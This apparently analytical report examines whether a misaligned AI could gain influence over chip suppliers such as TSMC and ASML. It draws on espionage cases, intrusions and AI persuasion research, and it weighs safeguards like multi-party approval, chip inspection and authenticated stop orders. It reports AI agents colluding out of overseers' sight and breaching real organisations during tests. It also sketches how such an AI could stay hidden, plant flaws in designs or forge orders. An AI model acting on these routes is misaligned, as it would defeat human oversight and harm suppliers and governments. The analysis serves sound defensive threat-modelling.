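In the second TSMC case, prosecutors charged a former deputy manager, also surnamed Chen, on 20 July 2026 with copying 21 documents for use in China, and asked for seven years in prison. TSMC had detected the copying and recovered every document, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employee over alleged theft of trade secrets*. Prosecutors say Chen planned a chip company in China with Ding Xiaohu, a Hong Kong-born man whom they accuse of recruiting for a Chinese military office. Herald Business' *Taiwan prosecutors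 seek 7-year prison term for ex-TSMC employee* reported that Ding died in detention in February.

Besides taking files, the two men allegedly planned to hire Taiwanese engineers who would "infiltrate Taiwan's semiconductor industry" and send technology back, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan charges ex-TSMC employee over attempted tech leak to China*. People placed inside several firms could in principle do more than steal, but the prosecutors describe a plan to move knowledge rather than to change what the firms did, and no court has ruled on the charges.

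Knowledge that leaves a supplier can still change the supply chain over a decade. On 22 October 2026 the Seoul High Court sentenced a former Samsung employee to five years for leaking the company's technology. The Chinese memory maker CXMT had hired him in 2016, according to a CNBC report relayed in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος' *Τσιπ: Η μάχη για τα ταλέντα και η άνοδος της Κίνας*. A Counterpoint analyst told CNBC that experienced engineers from abroad had helped Chinese chipmakers overcome technical obstacles. CXMT is now the company most likely to become the fourth maker of HBM. Leaks like this slowly increase the number of firms at a given step of production, which helps an AI that needs only one willing supplier.

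Many of the thefts in court records are much less consequential. A former SK hynix employee was jailed for 18 months for taking documents on camera sensors, and he described some of the documents in a job application to a Chinese company. SK hynix got most of the material back, according to The Standard's *Former SK Hynix employee jailed for leaking information to a Chinese firm*.

ASML has had at least three known cases. Yu Zongchang, a former ASML engineer, set up two companies a month apart in 2014, one in California and one in Beijing. ASML's lawyer told a Californian court that the companies worked together to obtain ASML's technology and transfer it to China, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Asia Times reports that ASML accused Yu of stealing two million lines of source code. ASML won $845 million in damages from the Californian company, which was already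 bankrupt.

ASML disclosed the second case in 2023. A former employee in China had taken data on its technology, possibly in breach of export controls, but ASML did not consider the loss "material to our business", BBC's *US-China chip war* reported. In the third case, a Rotterdam court sentenced a Russian engineer to three years in prison in July 2025 for sharing files with a contact in Russia, according to Reuters' *Former ASML employee gets jail sentence for leaking tech files* (2025). The files came from ASML and the Dutch chipmaker NXP, and he passed them on over a year and a half, according to NL Times' *Court sentences Russian man to 3 years in prison*. He denied being a spy.

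None of these thefts is known to have produced a working EUV machine or given anyone influence over ASML's decisions. That fits the argument that stolen drawings don't replace mirrors, clean rooms and experienced staff. It is weaker evidence of what an AI could do with stolen material, since an AI could read two million lines of code in a day and might see uses for them that a thief would miss.

### Intrusions that stopped production

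Computer viruses can stop a chip factory quickly, though so far not for long. On 3 August 2018 a variant of WannaCry, malware that had spread around the world the year before, infected machines at TSMC's plants in Taiwan. It came in on a new machine that nobody had checked properly before connecting it to the network. TSMC had 80 percent of the affected machines working again within two days and expected to restore the rest on the third day. The company first estimated the damage at about $250 million, or 3 percent of that quarter's revenue, and later booked a loss of roughly NT$2.6 billion ($85 million).

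Nobody had aimed the virus at TSMC, and nobody gained anything from it. It showed that one infected machine could interrupt several sites at once, so spreading production across sites protects less against malicious software than against earthquakes. Even a complete three-day shutdown would have lost less than 1 percent of a year's output. A deliberate attacker might do far more damage, for instance by ruining settings that take months to restore, but no chipmaker has reported an attack of that kind.

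The most expensive later case started with a ransomware attack in February 2023 on MKS Instruments, a smaller American company that makes lasers, vacuum gauges and other parts for chipmaking machines. MKS estimated its lost or delayed sales at about $200 million. Applied Materials, one of the largest makers of chipmaking equipment, then warned that an attack on a supplier it didn't name would cut its sales by about $250 million in the next quarter. Hoya, the main maker of EUV mask blanks, had to halt some plants and an ordering system after an intrusion in March 2024. Its eyeglass lens customers seem to have suffered most, and no shortage of mask blanks followed.

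The Dutch newspaper NRC reported in 2023 that a hacking group linked to China had quietly been inside NXP's network from late 2017 until early 2020, looking for chip designs. NXP said the theft had done it no material harm. In more than two years there, the group would at least have had time to alter a design if it had wanted to.

In the latest known leak at TSMC, in November 2026, a seller offered what he claimed were 46,000 records on its staff, including addresses, identity numbers and bank details. TSMC confirmed that some data on current and former employees had leaked from a cloud provider and said it had found no evidence of an intrusion into its own systems, according to TechRadar's *TSMC confirms cyberattack and data breach*. The leak revealed nothing about chips, but anyone who wanted to bribe, threaten or impersonate TSMC's engineers could use a list like this, and a misaligned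 AI could work through the whole list at once.

Among thefts from suppliers, stealing keys comes closest to giving the thief control as well as information. Hackers who broke into Nvidia in 2022 stole two of the certificates it used to sign software, which other criminals then used to make malware look like Nvidia's. The on-chip controls that governments have discussed would also depend on secret keys. Anyone who stole the key used to renew a chip's licence could keep the chip running after the authorities had decided to stop it.

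### The few known cases of control

Chip suppliers have reported no case of an outsider secretly steering their production. This is weaker evidence than it sounds that none has occurred, because a successful case would look like ordinary business and might leave no trace. Thefts and stoppages are easier to detect, since stolen files can turn up in the wrong place and a halt in production is obvious.

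The clearest example from another industry is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than a hundred governments. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought it in 1970 and had the machines designed so that the two agencies could read the messages. Most of the staff didn't know, though a few engineers became suspicious. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992, and after the publicity that followed, several governments cancelled or suspended their contracts, but others kept buying. The CIA sold its share only in 2018, and journalists published the full story in 2020.

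The Crypto AG case shows that a handful of people can corrupt a product for decades while hundreds of honest colleagues build and sell it. The company's customers were governments with good reason to check the machines. The Soviet Union and China never bought them, so suspicion did protect some governments. The agencies also had advantages that an AI would lack. They had help from friendly officials, and they owned the company outright after buying it for less than $6 million, whereas nobody could buy Nvidia or ASML unnoticed.

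Open control of a supplier is much less stable than covert control. The Chinese company Wingtech owned Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars and electronics. In September 2025 the Dutch government used an emergency law from 1952 to give itself a veto over Nexperia's main decisions, and a court suspended the chief executive a week later. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, where the company packaged most of its chips, and managers there told staff not to follow instructions from the Netherlands. Carmakers ran short of parts. In November the Dutch government suspended its order.

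Nexperia's owner lost control of the head office within days despite having every legal right to it, and the head office lost control of its largest plant almost as fast. If an AI's influence over a supplier became public, several governments would probably act against it in the same way at once. Nexperia also shows that a government needs very few people to take a plant from a company if the managers and the police are on its side.

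### AI agents that broke into other organisations

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test they were taking would be scored.

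Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. A supplier attacked by a misaligned AI may therefore notice before the developer can warn it.

At the end of July, Anthropic reported that three of its own models had breached three real organisations, in some cases as early as April, during cybersecurity tests that staff had set up wrongly. One of the models, Mythos 5, had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

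These cases show that AI agents can get into real organisations without anyone intending it. They do not test the harder parts of capturing a supplier. The agents were pursuing tasks inside a test or trying to do well on one, and there is no sign that they sought lasting influence over the organisations they entered. Chip factories also keep their production machines on networks that are harder to reach than a website for developers, though the 2018 virus at TSMC and the intrusion at NXP show that such barriers can fail.

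An attack by 700 agents is also easy to notice. A misaligned AI that wanted to stay in ASML's network for years would presumably use a few copies and move slowly, as the human intruders at NXP did. The 2026 incidents provide little evidence about whether current systems could do that.

People can also direct the agents. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The group succeeded in only a few cases, partly because the model sometimes reported false findings. Chemical companies make chip materials, so some of the targets were not far from the chip supply chain.

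| Case | What the intruder gained | Time before discovery | Effect on production |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's process files, 2023–2025 | Knowledge | Nearly two years | None reported |
| NXP, 2017–2020 | Knowledge | More than two years | None reported |
| TSMC virus, 2018 | Disruption | Immediate | Partial stoppage for about three days |
| MKS Instruments, 2023 | Disruption | Immediate | Delayed equipment sales worth hundreds of millions of dollars |
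| Crypto AG, 1970–2018 | Control | Decades | None, which kept it secret |
| Nexperia, 2025 | Control, openly contested | Immediate | Shortage of car chips |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Access, apparently in search of knowledge | Days | Not a chip supplier |

### How far the evidence on persuasion reaches

An AI trying to keep a supplier delivering may do better by persuading people than by breaking into computers. In June 2026, researchers from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, published the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). They found that AI systems changed minds more than champion debaters did and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money.

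In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. A conversation with a strong model moved opinions by roughly ten points on a 100-point scale, about 40 to 50 percent more than a short written message did. Training a model to persuade raised the effect by up to 51 percent. The models persuaded mostly by supplying many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Between 36 and 42 percent of the change in opinion remained a month later.

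Neither study included anyone with responsibilities like those of a chief executive or a minister. Participants talked to the AI alone, about questions where changing their minds had few consequences for them, and nobody was paid to argue the other side afterwards. An official deciding whether ASML should withdraw its engineers would hear from colleagues, lawyers and allied governments. The effect also faded, and a refusal has to hold for months or years, so the AI would have to keep making its case.

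Still, a small shift could matter if a decision was close. If five officials vote independently on a refusal and each has a 60 percent chance of supporting it, a majority will approve it 68 percent of the time. If an AI lowered each official's chance by ten points, that figure would fall to 50 percent. The experiments don't measure votes like these, and ten points on an opinion scale is not ten points of probability. But an AI would not need to win anyone over completely, and the result about debate champions suggests that a skilled human opponent in the room may not be enough to cancel its influence.

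The donation result is probably a closer comparison for what an AI would ask of ordinary employees, such as passing on a document or overlooking an irregularity. But employees in Taiwan who complied would risk prison, which donors do not.

### AI that advises suppliers and AI that acts for them

Suppliers are bringing AI into their work for ordinary commercial reasons. In 2024 TSMC and Synopsys began using Nvidia's cuLitho in production. The software speeds up the calculation that turns a chip design into mask patterns, which must allow for how light spreads in the machine. Nvidia says that 350 of its H100 systems can do the work of 40,000 CPU systems. Since 2020 Synopsys has also sold a tool that searches through possible chip layouts by itself. In October 2025 Samsung announced a factory project with more than 50,000 Nvidia GPUs, in which AI would help with everything from design to quality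 control.

Most of this is specialised software that has no goals beyond its calculation and could not plan anything. But general-purpose models have started to appear in the same places. Google's AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini language models, proposed a simplification to an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips. Engineers put the change into a forthcoming chip after it passed their tests of whether the circuit still computed the right answers.

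It matters whether a person or an independent test checks an AI's output before it takes effect. A model that summarises customer files for a manager can mislead, but it only advises. AlphaEvolve proposed a change that others could check. A controller that adjusts a machine's settings between wafers acts directly, and factories have used simple versions for decades, within fixed limits. Replacing such a controller with a general-purpose agent would remove the check, and a misaligned agent could then lower yields or favour one customer's wafers without persuading anyone.

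Advice can be nearly as powerful if nobody examines it. Engineers accept a defect analysis because they don't have time to repeat it. The test that AlphaEvolve's change passed shows that a circuit computes correctly on the inputs it is supposed to receive, so it might not reveal an extra function that someone had built into a stop mechanism.

Information also flows from chip suppliers to AI systems. In 2023, Samsung's chip engineers pasted confidential source code and meeting notes into ChatGPT, and the company then banned such tools from its devices. Two years later, it announced plans to use AI throughout its factories. This was consistent with the ban, which covered outside services, because the new project would use Samsung's own computers. Still, companies evidently become less cautious about AI tools quickly when the tools promise higher output.

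The two industries also have financial ties. In September 2025, ASML invested €1.3 billion in the French AI developer Mistral, taking about 11 percent of the company and a seat on its strategic committee. ASML planned to use Mistral's models in its products, research and operations. The investment gives ASML influence over Mistral. The models could carry influence in the other direction, though ASML would have more opportunity than most customers to inspect how Mistral trained them.

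AI companies have far more influence as customers. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, provided well over half of TSMC's revenue in 2025. That October, OpenAI signed preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK hynix and projected that its data centre programme would need up to 900,000 memory wafers a month. AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to about a tenth of its shares if OpenAI bought enough of its chips. None of this suggests that an AI was involved in the deals. But a supplier that refused a misaligned AI's developer would be refusing one of its largest customers, and in AMD's case possibly one of its largest shareholders.

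### Safeguards in use and safeguards on paper

Requiring several parties to approve a decision is an old protection against one corrupt person. It protects against capture by an AI only if the parties must all approve continuing to supply the AI, rather than stopping. Suppose that three parties each have an independent 10 percent chance of being captured, and that any party that isn't captured will object to supplying the AI. If deliveries continue only while all three approve, the AI must capture all three, and its chance of doing so is $0.1^3$, or 0.1 percent. If deliveries stop only when all three agree to stop them, the AI needs to capture only one, and its chance is $1 - 0.9^3$, or 27 percent.

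The safer rule would also stop some deliveries by mistake. If each of the three parties independently made a mistaken objection 5 percent of the time, about 14 percent of deliveries would be stopped by mistake ($1 - 0.95^3$).

Export licences already follow the safer rule to some extent, because ASML may need permission from more than one government. A misaligned AI would most likely be running in an American data centre, and TSMC can supply chips to one through Nvidia without similar permission. Those deliveries continue until somebody with the authority stops them. Governments could require regular approval of the very largest domestic orders, but the AI industry would resist, and no country does this for AI chips to guard against misaligned AI.

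Isolated control systems are partly in use. After the 2018 virus, TSMC and other Taiwanese firms helped the industry association SEMI write a security standard for chipmaking machines, which SEMI published in 2022. It covers areas including supported operating systems and malware protection. In a filing reported by Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court, 智慧財產及商業法院 (2026), TSMC also described strict rules on staff's remote access to its servers and confidentiality contracts for every employee. The case was against another employee accused of taking trade secrets despite these rules.

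A chip factory that cut every outside connection would keep out hackers and AI agents, but it would also block a stop command from people trying to control an AI. ASML monitors its EUV machines over a network connection, and the reported ability to switch them off remotely presumably needs one too. One middle option is a separate, simple link that can carry only a stop command, but nobody has said publicly that such a link exists.

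Independent inspection of finished chips works in the laboratory on older designs. In 2023 researchers in Bochum, Germany, photographed four chips with an electron microscope and compared the images with design files in which colleagues had made 40 small changes. They found 37. The three they missed were all on the newest chip, made at 28 nanometres, and AI accelerators have features packed many times more densely. The method destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only samples. It also can't detect a flaw that was already in the design files, which is where an AI that helped design the chip would put one.

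Inspectors could look for hidden functions by having a second team, with different tools, check the most important parts of the design, such as the stop mechanism. A mechanism of a few tens of thousands of transistors is small enough for people to examine closely. Military buyers pay for some extra assurance of this kind. Companies have their own teams verify commercial AI chips, but no outside body examines the chips for hidden functions.

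The last safeguard is a way to order a supplier to stop deliveries without relying on AI at any point. This partly exists. The American commerce department can send a company a letter that imposes a licence requirement at once, as it did to Nvidia in August 2022 to stop sales of its best chips to China, and sending a letter to a named executive needs no AI. The weakness is forgery. In early 2024 fraudsters faked the voices and faces of colleagues on a video call, and an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million. An AI could similarly fake an order to resume deliveries, or cast doubt on a real order to stop them.

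Governments could deal with much of this with little effort by agreeing code words in advance, calling back on known numbers and sending an official in person. They would also need to name the people at ASML, TSMC and the memory makers who would receive the order, and rehearse it with them. The Dutch government reportedly simulated an invasion of Taiwan, but no government has announced a similar exercise for a misaligned AI. These measures would also protect only the order itself. The officials deciding whether to send it would still be reading evidence that AI systems had probably helped to collect, translate and summarise. Governments could keep a few analysts who can work from the original records, but that would take more effort.
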